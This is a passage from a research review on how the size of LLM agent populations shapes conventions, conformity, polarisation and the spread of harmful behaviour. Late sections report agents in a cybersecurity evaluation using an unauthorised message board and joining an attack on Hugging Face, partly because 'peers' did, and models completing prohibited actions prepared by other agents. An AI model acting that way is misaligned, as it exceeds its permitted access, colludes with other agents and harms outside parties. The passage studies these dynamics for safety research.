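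Tanaka's formula doesn't transfer directly to the naming game with rewards and memory. When fitted to GPT's result for "African" at ten agents, it predicts that "White" would win about one run in 12,600 with 100 agents, but "White" won about one in 53. The basin approximation is much closer, predicting one in 30. Tanaka's formula is probably so far off because agents in the Flint experiments respond to their memories in ways that a constant bias can't represent. Both calculations correctly predict that the same name wins almost every run in large populations, but they would give very different threshold sizes.

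### Fixed neighbours

When any agent can meet any other, adding agents also gives each one more potential partners. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) separated population size from the number of potential partners by using the same extracted probabilities in simulations on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In the sparsest network, each agent could meet only four fixed neighbours, regardless of population size.

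Agents reached consensus in every run on every network for 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. In 40 of those 42, the same word won most runs on every network. The other two used GPT. The table shows the results for "she" and "he".

| Agents | Anyone can meet anyone, runs won by "she" | Four fixed neighbours, runs won by "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 95% |
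| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

A larger population makes the outcome more certain in both arrangements, but a different word wins in each. The other exception was "tall" and "short", where "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs when any two agents could meet, and "short" won at least 94.5% when each agent had four neighbours. Both words in each pair are stable conventions for GPT, which is consistent with the idea that the pattern of contacts can change which word the population settles on. Population size can therefore be used to predict the winner only for a given pattern of contacts.

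Fixed neighbours also allowed one Llama population to agree. When any two agents could interact, no run with 1,000 or more agents reached consensus on "young" or "old", even within 100,000 rounds, so the earlier study's shorter time limit didn't cause its failures. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, every run reached consensus at every population size. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled each agent's four neighbours before each interaction, no run reached consensus. Meeting the same partners repeatedly, rather than having few partners, made agreement possible. Fixed neighbours barely helped with "less" and "more", where only 10% of runs with 1,000 agents reached consensus and no larger population did.

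### How far the results reach

The four models in the Flint experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and the three open ones ran in a compressed form. Collective bias differed so much between these models that it is hard to predict from these results what a current model would do. Every population also consisted of copies of a single model. Mixing models might weaken a shared tendency or produce a new one, but neither the original experiments nor the network study tested this.

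In a separate check, the models answered factual questions about the rules and the remembered rounds. Their accuracy was nearly always above 80%, and it was lowest when they had to count how often a player had used a word. Since collective bias depends on how models respond to their memories, some of it may come from these counting errors rather than from the words' meanings. The results still held qualitatively when Flint and colleagues changed the memory length, the temperature and the size of the penalty for a mismatch.

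The word pairs carry social meaning, but in the game they are only labels, so agents that agree on "gay" instead of "straight" have not treated anyone differently. Flint and colleagues therefore use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individual agents favour and what the population adopts, not a conflict with human values. To measure harm, a researcher would need conventions with consequences, such as a safe and an unsafe way of handling passwords.

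Flint and colleagues also tested a conversational version with more realistic communication, in which agents give a short reason for their choice and their partners remember it. Neutral agents again developed a collective bias that grew stronger with population size. This version cost more to run, which limited the population sizes and the number of runs, and it is still unknown whether conversation also produces reversals.

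## Conformity to the majority and the size at which groups agree or split

In the naming game, an agent learns about the others one partner at a time, but an agent that can see everyone's choice can follow the majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly language models follow the majority and how many can reach unanimous agreement. *Science Advances* published the final version in August 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

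### Majority force

N agents start evenly split between two options with arbitrary names such as "k" and "z". The simulator picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current options, and asks which option it wants to support. Agents have no memory, can't see their own current option and get no reward or instruction to agree. Models often prefer one label to another, so the researchers swapped the labels at random during each run to cancel out this preference.

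The average opinion, m, is the number of agents that support the first option minus the number that support the second, divided by N. It is 0 if the group is evenly split, 0.2 if 60% support the first option, and 1 if everyone does. De Marzo and colleagues recorded how often agents chose the first option at different values of m and fitted the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\bigr]$$

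where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The constant $\beta$ is the majority force. At $\beta = 0$, agents choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the majority's option. The curve fitted nine of the ten models well, the exception being GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Physicists use the same formula in the Curie-Weiss model of magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others. Heat disrupts the alignment, so a high majority force corresponds to a low temperature. Below a critical temperature the atoms align and the material becomes magnetic.

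The critical value of $\beta$ for agents is 1. When the average opinion is $m$, the agents' new choices average $\tanh(\beta m)$, which is close to $\beta m$ if $m$ is small. A slight majority therefore shrinks if $\beta$ is below 1 and grows if $\beta$ is above 1. The majority stops growing when $m = \tanh(\beta m)$. The table applies these formulas to a group in which 60% currently support one option.

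| Majority force | Chance that an agent chooses the majority's option | Share the majority settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% (no majority) |
| 1.5 | 65% | 93% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% |
| 3 | 77% | 99.7% |

In simulations with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Each agent updated ten times on average.

### Unanimity and the size limits

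A majority force above 1 produces a lasting majority but doesn't guarantee unanimity. At $\beta = 2$, about 2% of choices go to the minority option. That is one dissenter in a group of 50 and about 21 in a group of 1,000. If we treat the choices as independent, the group of 50 has no dissenters about a third of the time, and the group of 1,000 has none about once in two billion. Unanimity needs a majority force of roughly

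$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is the value at which the expected number of dissenters is about one. Above it, the time to unanimity grows with the logarithm of N. Below it, unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the waiting time grows exponentially with N.

De Marzo and colleagues also found that majority force fell in larger groups for most models. They define a model's critical group size, which this report calls a threshold size, as the N at which its majority force drops to $\beta_t$. The last two columns below are calculated from the formulas.

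| Model | Estimated limit | Majority force at the limit | Majority share at that force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents | 1.7 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reached at 1,000 | above 3.5 | above 99.9% |

The limits rose roughly exponentially with the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is the least certain of the three because its timing data include only one run with 1,000 agents and three with 500.

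These limits are for unanimity, and a group slightly larger than its limit may still have an overwhelming majority. Like the any-harm probability, this measure depends on every agent, so a single agent can change the result for the whole run. For many safety questions, 96% of agents making the same bad choice would be about as harmful as 100%.

In another simulation, the researchers divided a group whenever its agents failed to agree, then ran each part separately. They divided a group of 150 Llama agents repeatedly until the parts, one of which had 25 members, were small enough to agree. The factions form because the simulator separates the agents. The agents have no memory and don't know their own current option, so they have no decision to stick to, although AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes such groups as splitting into two factions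 that each stick to their decision.

Larger groups also make the list in the prompt longer, so models might follow the majority less because they miscount it. To test this, De Marzo and colleagues asked the models which of two letters was more frequent in sequences of up to 501 letters. When the two letters were almost equally common, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time with 501 letters and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, even though GPT-4 Turbo follows majorities much more strongly. Counting ability therefore doesn't explain the difference between models. It could still explain a little of the decline with group size, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% with 51 letters to 76% with 501.

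### Majorities against the agents' own preference

Arbitrary letters show conformity by itself, but models often have a preference between real options. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, such as "open borders" and "closed borders", and six were trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta". The response curve now needs a second constant, the bias h:

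$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1 + \tanh(\beta(m + h))\bigr]$$

A bias of 0.2 affects an agent as much as shifting the average opinion by 0.2 toward its preferred option. The next table shows the outcomes for two biases at a majority force of 2 when 95% of agents start with the option they don't prefer.

| Bias | Chance of choosing the preferred option in an evenly split group | Chance when 95% hold the other option | Long-run result in a large group |
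|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 69% | 6% | 94% still hold the other option |
| 0.3 | 77% | 8% | Most hold the preferred option |

In both rows, slightly more than 5% of agents choose their preferred option, so the majority starts to shrink. With a bias of 0.2 it stops shrinking at 94%. With a bias of 0.3 it keeps shrinking until the preferred option takes over. The greatest bias that a majority can hold out against is

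$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This gives 0.14 at $\beta = 1.5$, 0.27 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.43 at $\beta = 3$, so agents that conform more can remain stuck against stronger preferences. Physicists call such states metastable, meaning that they last a long time although another state is more favourable.

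Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on gender self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some runs settled on each option, and when 90% did, nearly all runs settled on biological sex classification. When the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma groups settled on renewable energy from every starting point.

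More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the boundary, the researchers chose 20 pairs per model and ran each pair ten times, starting with 95% of agents on the less preferred option. The formula distinguished fairly accurately between pairs where agents stayed with that option and pairs where they returned to the preferred one.

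Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, writes that populations often fell into misaligned states because early interactions created a false majority. In the published runs, however, the experimenters set the starting majority, and the Gemma groups that started evenly split did not end up misaligned. The results therefore show that a misaligned majority can last, but they are much weaker evidence of how often one would form on its own.

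As in the naming game experiments, "misaligned" means only that a group goes against its agents' own bias, so the outcome isn't necessarily harmful.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

Researchers can create a majority by adding agents that never change their option. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 such stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma agents that preferred "gender self-identification". The group switched to "biological sex classification" and stayed there after the stubborn agents left. In a similar test with renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

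A group's choice can depend on its history, an effect called hysteresis. To measure it, the researchers started with 30 stubborn agents for one option, gradually replaced them with 30 for the other, and then reversed the process. With the same number of stubborn agents present, the 50 regular agents could hold either option, depending on which side had been stronger before. The agents had no memory, but each saw a list that reflected the group's past.

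The Curie-Weiss equations also predict how many stubborn agents it takes to tip a group. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per regular agent, s the option they all support (+1 or −1), and M the average opinion of everyone, including the stubborn agents. At equilibrium,

$$M = \tanh\bigl[\beta(M+h)\bigr] + z(s - M)$$

The tipping point is the value of z at which the group's current majority is no longer a solution. With a majority force of 2 and a bias of 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to push 50 regular ones off their preferred option, but only two or three to bring them back. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases. Such a figure should be reported with the direction of the push, because a group is much easier to tip towards its bias than away from it.

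Since z is a ratio, the formula implies that ten times as many regular agents need ten times as many stubborn ones, provided that $\beta$ and h stay the same. Larger groups would also stay misaligned for longer. A few chance choices can realign a small group, but in the Curie-Weiss model the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with N. The hysteresis experiments all used 50 regular agents, so neither prediction has been tested directly.

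### Opposite trends in majority force

The supplement to the misalignment study tests how $\beta$ and h depend on group size, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini with 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents and three opinion pairs. As groups grew, majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly, while bias tended to fall. The first study found that majority force fell for most models.

Adding agents can make a misaligned majority stable if bias falls with group size, or remove it if majority force falls. If majority force stays at 2 while bias falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the bias drops below the boundary of 0.27, so a misaligned majority that a small group would abandon becomes stable in a large one. If bias instead stays at 0.1 while majority force falls from 2 to 1.2, the boundary drops from 0.27 to 0.05, which is below the bias, so a misaligned majority that was stable in a small group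 disappears in a large one.

De Marzo and colleagues don't discuss the conflict. The two studies' group sizes overlap too much to explain it, since GPT-4o reached its limit at about 80 agents in the first study, well within the range of the second.

The most likely explanation is that the studies tested different models. The first study used models from 2023 and 2024, and the decline affected the strongest ones least. With 1,000 agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the level needed for unanimity. The newer models may likewise keep their majority force in groups of 500.

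The options also changed, from meaningless letters in the first study to real opinions in the second. The first study swapped the labels to cancel any preference for one letter, but such a preference still flattens the averaged curve. If agents have a true majority force of 3 and a bias of 0.3 towards one label, the average over both arrangements has the same slope at an even split as an unbiased curve with a majority force of about 1.5. A letter preference could make agents look less conformist than they are. This would explain why the majority force falls with group size only if the preference grew with group size, and in the second study bias shrank as groups grew.

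The prompts' wording is a third possible explanation, since the first prompt described the others as "your friends" and the second described them as AI agents. In both studies, some models' curves changed with the wording. Testing one model at every group size, with both kinds of options and both prompts, would show which difference matters. Until someone does this, neither trend can safely be used to predict how groups of several thousand would behave.

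### Camps in the Flag Game

*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) has a correct answer and gives agents different information, unlike the previous two experiments. The simulator picks one of 28 striped or triangular flags and shows each agent a random part of it, about a sixteenth of the area. The agents have to name the country. In each interaction, one agent tells another its current guess and gives a one-sentence reason. Listeners remember at most eight messages, so the prompt doesn't keep growing with N.

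The main test of group size used GPT-4o agents, with about 40 runs at each size. A run counts as a consensus if at least 85% of agents name the same country, and as polarised if there is no consensus and at least two countries are each named by at least 25% of agents. Pavlova and Tanaka also varied these cut-offs, which gives the ranges below.

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarised |
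|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% |

Accuracy, the average share of agents that name the right country, was highest with 16 agents. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* presents this as evidence that multi-agent systems in general have an optimal operating range. The peak is uncertain, because with 40 runs a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and correct consensus differs by only about 12 points between 16 and 128 agents. The change in how groups fail is much clearer. About three in ten groups of four agreed on the wrong country, while groups of 128 never did and split more often.

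Each agent's view shows part of a flag, which may point to the true country, point to a rival with a similar flag, or fit many countries. Agents with clear evidence mostly keep their guess, and the rest copy what they hear. If a share $a$ of the possible views points to a particular country, the probability that at least one of N agents sees such a view is $1-(1-a)^N$, the same formula as for any-harm probability. The table uses values from the theoretical part of the study, in which 29% of views point to the true country and 16% point to the rival.

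| Agents | Someone has clear evidence for the truth | Someone has clear evidence for the rival | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 34% |
| 16 | 99.6% | 94% | 93% |
| 64 | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A small group may have no clear evidence, or only misleading evidence, so all its agents can agree on a wrong answer. A large group nearly always includes firm supporters of both countries. Neither side can convert the other, and each keeps winning over some of the undecided agents. Unlike the divided groups of Llama agents, these groups contain real camps, because the firm supporters on each side continue to see different evidence from those on the other.

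This theory explains the change from wrong agreement to splits better than it explains the peak at 16. With the shares above and neutral copying, where undecided agents accept either country equally readily, it predicts that average accuracy rises steadily from 57% for a single agent towards 65% for a large group. Pavlova and Tanaka get a peak, at 32 agents, only when they use the evidence measured in each run. The best group size may therefore depend on which flags and views the runs happened to include.

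### When agreement is the harm

Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be safer than a false consensus, because some agents still hold the correct belief and could persuade the others. Larger groups kept more correct beliefs in circulation, but in another of their experiments the same proportion of well-informed agents corrected a smaller share of the others. They gave one eighth of the agents a view that clearly identified the German flag. Averaged over ten runs, accuracy after ten rounds improved by 40 percentage points with 8 agents but by only about 17 with 128.

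Whether agreement is good also depends on the task. Programs that need a common file format benefit from all choosing the same one, whichever it is, but trading programs that all sell at once can cause a crash. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, notes that consensus among AI agents may be desirable in political decisions, while synchronisation is dangerous in flash crashes. If majority force falls as groups grow, the same change in behaviour makes the programs choosing a format do worse and the market safer.

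In the Flag Game, the best group size depends on the penalty for a wrong consensus. Suppose a group acts only when it agrees. It gains one point for a correct consensus, loses some number of points for a wrong one, and gets zero if it doesn't agree. The midpoints of the ranges above give these average scores per run.

| Agents | A wrong consensus costs nothing | It costs 1 point | It costs 5 points |
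|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.21 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Going from 4 to 128 agents lowers the score if mistakes carry no penalty and raises it if a mistake loses as much as a correct answer gains. The comparison between 16 and 128 agents at the highest penalty is less certain, because anywhere from none to about four of the 16-agent runs could count as a wrong consensus.

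## Harm that spreads from agent to agent

A false claim or a harmful shortcut often starts with one or two agents, before there is a majority to conform to, and reaches the others through messages, shared files or stored memories. Each agent that receives it resists or adopts it, and may pass it on. Adding agents can raise or lower the measured harm, depending mostly on how many contacts each agent has and how many agents start the spread.

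### The epidemic model

Researchers borrow the SIR model from epidemiology. It divides a population into susceptible agents, which haven't adopted the behaviour, infectious agents, which have adopted it and pass it on, and recovered agents, which have stopped. If s and i are the susceptible and infectious shares, then

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -\beta s i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = \beta s i - \gamma i$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\gamma$ is the recovery rate. The transmission rate is the number of contacts per round, c, multiplied by the chance q that a contact leads to adoption. At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, each infectious agent passes the behaviour to an average of

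$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma} = \frac{cq}{\gamma}$$

others before it recovers. An outbreak grows only if $R_0$ is above 1, as *When Small Acts Scale* (2025) notes in applying the idea to social norms. For example, an agent with four contacts per round, a 10% chance of persuading each and a 20% chance of recovering per round has an $R_0$ of 2.

If the outbreak takes hold, the share of agents that ever adopt the behaviour, z, solves $z = 1 - e^{-R_0 z}$. This share is 58% when $R_0$ is 1.5, 80% when it is 2 and 94% when it is 3. N doesn't appear in the equation, so the eventual harm rate should be about the same for 1,000 agents as for 100,000 if the three rates don't change.

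Each agent's number of contacts often grows with the number of agents in the simulation. In the emergency planning simulation in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a message that an agent decides to share goes to a random 70% of all agents. Suppose that 1% of recipients adopt a false claim and that each adopter shares it once. Early on, each adopter would produce an average of about 0.7 new adopters in a simulation with 100 agents, so the claim would tend to die out. With 1,000 agents, the average would be about 7, and the claim would tend to spread.

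| Agents | Recipients, if 70% get each message | New adopters per adopter | New adopters, if seven agents get each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 7 | 0.07 |

With the 70% rule, the claim dies out in small populations but can take over in those with more than about 143 agents. The agents are equally gullible at every size, so the threshold comes entirely from the rule about who receives messages.

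### One source in a larger population

Even with a constant contact rate, the harm rate at a fixed time can fall as the number of agents, N, grows. If the number of affected agents at most doubles each round, one source can lead to at most 32 affected agents after five rounds, which is all agents in a population of 32 but only 3.2% of a population of 1,000.

In practice, growth slows as affected agents increasingly contact others that are already affected. Without recovery, and with a growth rate that starts at one doubling per round, the affected share after t rounds is

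$$i(t) = \frac{i_0 2^t}{1 - i_0 + i_0 2^t}$$

where $i_0$ is the share at the start.

| Rounds | 32 agents, one source | 1,000 agents, one source | 1,000 agents, about 31 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 3% | 51% |
| 10 | 97% | 51% | 97% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 97% | 99.9% |

Population size makes no difference to these averages when the starting share is the same. Larger populations would look much safer in a study that always started with one source and stopped after five rounds. But a single source eventually reaches everyone, and a larger population adds only a modest delay, because the time to reach half the population grows with the logarithm of N. That takes about 5 rounds for 32 agents, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million. *Agent Smith* (2024), an early demonstration with up to a million simulated agents, likewise reported exponential spread from a single agent.

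These averages don't account for chance, and a single source may recover before it persuades anyone. In the standard random version of the SIR model, an outbreak from one source dies out early with probability $1/R_0$, and an outbreak from k sources does so with probability $(1/R_0)^k$. If $R_0$ is 2, half of all runs with one source die out early, however large the population, but practically none with 31 sources do. With a fixed starting share, a larger N means more sources, so a large outbreak becomes more likely.

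A behaviour may spread between AI agents more unevenly than the standard model assumes. In the experiments in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents affected by time step 30 didn't pass the behaviour on, while the top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. Uneven spread makes outbreaks less predictable. If every affected agent passed a behaviour to exactly two others, it would always take hold in a large population. If one in five passed it to ten others and the rest to none, the average would still be two, but 83% of outbreaks from one source would die out.

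In the same experiments, a median of ten time steps passed between an agent's infection and the infections it caused, mainly because of how often the schedule gave agents a turn. If a simulator allows a fixed number of turns per time step, adding agents makes each one wait longer and slows the spread.

### Starting a behaviour and adopting it

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that start a harmful behaviour on their own from agents that adopt it from others. The distinction matters when $R_0$ is below 1, because each agent that starts the behaviour (a source) then leads to an average of $1/(1-R_0)$ affected agents, including itself, or five if $R_0$ is 0.8. A single source therefore affects about 5% of a population of 100 and 0.5% of a population of 1,000. But if 1% of agents are sources, there are ten among 1,000 agents,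 and the harm rate is about 5% at both sizes. In that case, interaction makes the harm rate five times that of independent agents, but the rate does not change with N.

To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 tasks each. The models took a prohibited action in 0% to 5% of normal tasks. When they inherited an unfinished task in which another model had already prepared the prohibited action, they carried it out in 40% to 95% of cases. Those rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly asked for the same action.

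With an adoption rate of 40%, $R_0$ would exceed 1 only if an agent reached more than 2.5 others before it stopped. But the experiment is a demanding test, because the experimenters built the unfinished tasks and left the harmful action ready to execute. An ordinary message from another agent might persuade far fewer. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure contact rates or whether affected agents passed the behaviour on, so we can't tell from their results whether it would spread through a population of any size.

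### Claims that need several sources

In the SIR model, each contact has an independent chance of transmission. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested whether this holds for language models by telling an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. The probability that the agent adopted the claim followed an S-shaped curve as the number of endorsements rose. For a plausible claim, it passed 50% with three endorsements from expert peers or about nine from unreliable ones. Sociologists use the term "complex contagion" for spread that requires reinforcement from several contacts.

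More contacts can slow the spread when agents respond to the share of their neighbours that believe a claim, as they did in Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations. One believer is 25% of an agent's contacts if the agent has four neighbours, but only 0.1% if it has 999. If every agent could see every other, a single source would therefore have less influence as N grows, whereas in the SIR model it would have more.

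If the starting share of believers and the number of neighbours per agent stay fixed, a larger population is more likely to contain a cluster of believers by chance. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of starting as a believer, has four neighbours, and adopts the claim if at least three of them believe it. The chance that at least one agent starts with three or more believing neighbours is roughly 10% in a population of 30 and over 97% in a population of 1,000. A claim could therefore start to spread somewhere in nearly every large population, although it might not get far.

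Banerjee and Moghaddas kept the number of agents at 30, so they didn't test whether it affects spread. They found that identical conditions could lead to either wide or limited spread. The claim reached more agents when connected agents tended to have neighbours in common, with an average of 67% of agents reached, compared with 43% on a nearly random network.

### Dilution without any spread

A group can look resistant to misinformation just because most of its members never received any. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to zero, one, two or all three agents in a debate. They compared the results with a majority vote among three agents that never interacted, with the same number misinformed. When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral judgements it was worse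 for all three models tested, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debating agents also decided by vote. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate helped in many cases.

The comparison is a useful null model for the effect of adding agents. Suppose a question has two possible answers, misinformed agents always choose the wrong one, and each of the other agents independently chooses the right one 80% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right.

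| Misinformed agents | Group of 3 | Group of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64% | 94% |
| One third | 64% | 66% |

With one misinformed agent in each group, the larger group does much better than the smaller one, even though no agent influences another. Most of that improvement disappears if both groups have the same share of misinformed agents.

### Experiments with several population sizes

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, varied both the number of bad actors and the population size. Their agents, copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, reviewed a security alert in pairs and chose to escalate or dismiss it. The prompt rewarded them for matching their partner, and each remembered its last five interactions. The experimenters then replaced k of the N agents with adversaries that always chose to dismiss. If the other agents dismiss with probability m, the chance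 that an ordinary agent's partner dismisses is

$$\phi = \frac{(N-k-1)m + k}{N-1}$$

Exposure depends on the share of adversaries in the population, apart from a small correction because agents don't meet themselves. When m = 60% and there are four adversaries, $\phi$ is 75% in a population of 12 but 63% in a population of 48. With 16 adversaries among 48 agents, the same share as four among 12, $\phi$ is 74%.

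To forecast dismissal rates under attack, Magistrali and Shani first measured how often agents in populations of 12 without adversaries dismissed the alert when they remembered zero to five dismissals. They then solved for the dismissal rate m at which agents exposed to $\phi$, which is calculated from m, dismiss at rate m. In populations of 12, the measured rates were 61% with two adversaries, 66% with four and 68% with five, all within one percentage point of the forecasts. Forecasts from the same measurements were within five points for ten combinations of adversary count and population size, with up to 48 agents.

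This is one of the few forecasts in this literature for populations larger than those used for fitting, but the test was lenient because a constant guess of 65% would also have passed for the three results above. Forecasts tended to be too high, and the outcome fell below the narrower prediction band in 8 of 12 conditions, including two run to check different serving software. All the runs with larger populations used the same model.

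Magistrali and Shani also count a population as captured if at least 75% of its ordinary agents choose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. This measure depends on the number of agents even when average behaviour doesn't. If ordinary agents each dismissed independently 70% of the time, a single round would reach the 75% mark 42% of the time with six such agents, but only about 5% of the time with 240. Small populations would look easier to capture because the share of agents dismissing varies more from round to round.

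*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) found that size had no notable effect in groups of 10 to 40 agents. In these groups, 80% of agents privately opposed a policy, but most of them didn't say so in public. The main experiments, with 20 agents, also tested whether one open dissenter could change this. Public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of eight models, and in 48% for GPT-4o. The comparison across sizes kept the mix of opinions constant, so it can't show what one dissenter would achieve in a larger group.

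Holding the number of harmful agents fixed can lead to the opposite conclusion from holding their share fixed. The table applies both approaches to the market simulation by Zhang and colleagues, in which the share of harmful traders needed to cause a collapse fell from 4.7% in the smaller market to 2.2% in the larger one.

| | 100 traders | 2,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful traders | 10%, above the threshold | 0.5%, below the threshold |
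| 3% harmful traders | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |

The larger market is safer when each market has ten harmful traders, but the smaller one is safer when 3% of the traders in each are harmful. Anyone claiming that larger systems are more or less vulnerable therefore needs to specify whether the number or the share of bad actors was held fixed.

### Composition at a constant size

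The number of bad actors sometimes seems to matter little. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated financial crisis with 104 agents, into which the researchers introduced 1, 5 or 10 extremists that never changed their views. The researchers measured signs of panic, such as the intention to join a bank run, on seven-point scales. The population's average rose by 2.80 points with 1 extremist and by 2.83 points with either 5 or 10.

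The experiment doesn't establish whether one extremist was enough to affect everyone. Chen and colleagues compared the final ratings with a survey taken before any interaction, so the increase includes any change that interaction would have caused without extremists. The averages also include the extremists' own ratings. Without those ratings, the average change was about 2.79 points with one extremist and 2.76 with ten. A run with normal interaction and no extremists would show how much of the increase the extremists caused.

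The position of bad actors can matter as much as their number. Passaro and colleagues measured what share of agents must be committed to a new convention to overturn an established one, in a population of 10,000 where some agents had far more contacts than others. The median share was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest. The team measured these shares at only one population size.

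Ordinary agents can also behave differently depending on their neighbours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for up to 15 days, with rules against theft, violence and arson. When all ten agents were based on Grok 4.1 Fast, 4.6% of their actions broke these rules. In a mixed town of three Grok, two Claude, three Gemini and two GPT-5-mini agents, the Grok agents broke them in 0.4% of their actions (10 of 2,277). Akkil and colleagues suggest that the norms of the surrounding agents restrained the Grok agents.

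The evidence for that explanation is limited. The figures come from one representative run per town, and a single Grok agent committed nine of the ten violations in the mixed town. The all-Grok population died out within four days, so its rate comes from a short period in a failing town. Comparing only the first four days of both towns would be fairer. The other models' rates changed less. Gemini's fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5%, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%.

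A change in the mix of agents can also look like an effect of size, even when the agents don't influence each other. If ten agents break rules in 4.6% of their actions and ten equally active agents that never break rules join them, the group's rate falls to 2.3%. A researcher who adds different models while increasing N therefore can't attribute a change in the rate to N.

The project page for SWARM (*System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*), the simulator introduced earlier, lists an "ecosystem collapse threshold" at 50% adversarial agents. The only evidence listed is the phrase "Phase transition", whereas most other findings on the page are listed with the number of runs. The page doesn't define collapse or give the population size. In a population of ten, the adversarial share can change only in steps of 10 percentage points, which is too coarse to locate a threshold precisely.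 The page also reports that populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones, and attributes this to the way the simulator priced harm to others. Without more detail, the 50% figure is a hypothesis to test at several population sizes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

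These agents were meant to work separately, one per run. Wu and colleagues checked whether similar connections were possible in public testing tools. In one tool, two environments that were meant to be separate could exchange data over a shared default network. Another tool's default settings prevented this. A run may therefore include more interacting agents than the researcher intended.

Some agents cited others' behaviour as a reason to continue. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, quotes one whose reason was "peers doing it". But Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 may therefore have been unusually willing to join, and many of them may have arrived at the same behaviour independently because they faced the same evaluation.

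About 58% of the agents joined, but the incident involved only one population size, so it can't show whether that proportion rises or falls as agents are added. If agents joined mainly because of the shared evaluation, a similar proportion might have joined with 120 agents on the board. If the behaviour spread from a few agents, the proportion would have depended on how many agents started it, the contacts between agents and how long it had to spread.

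## Price collusion as the number of sellers grows

Cooperation between sellers benefits them at their customers' expense, unlike cooperation in the free-riding games. Standard theory predicts that collusion gets harder to sustain as more sellers join, so more agents should mean less harm here.

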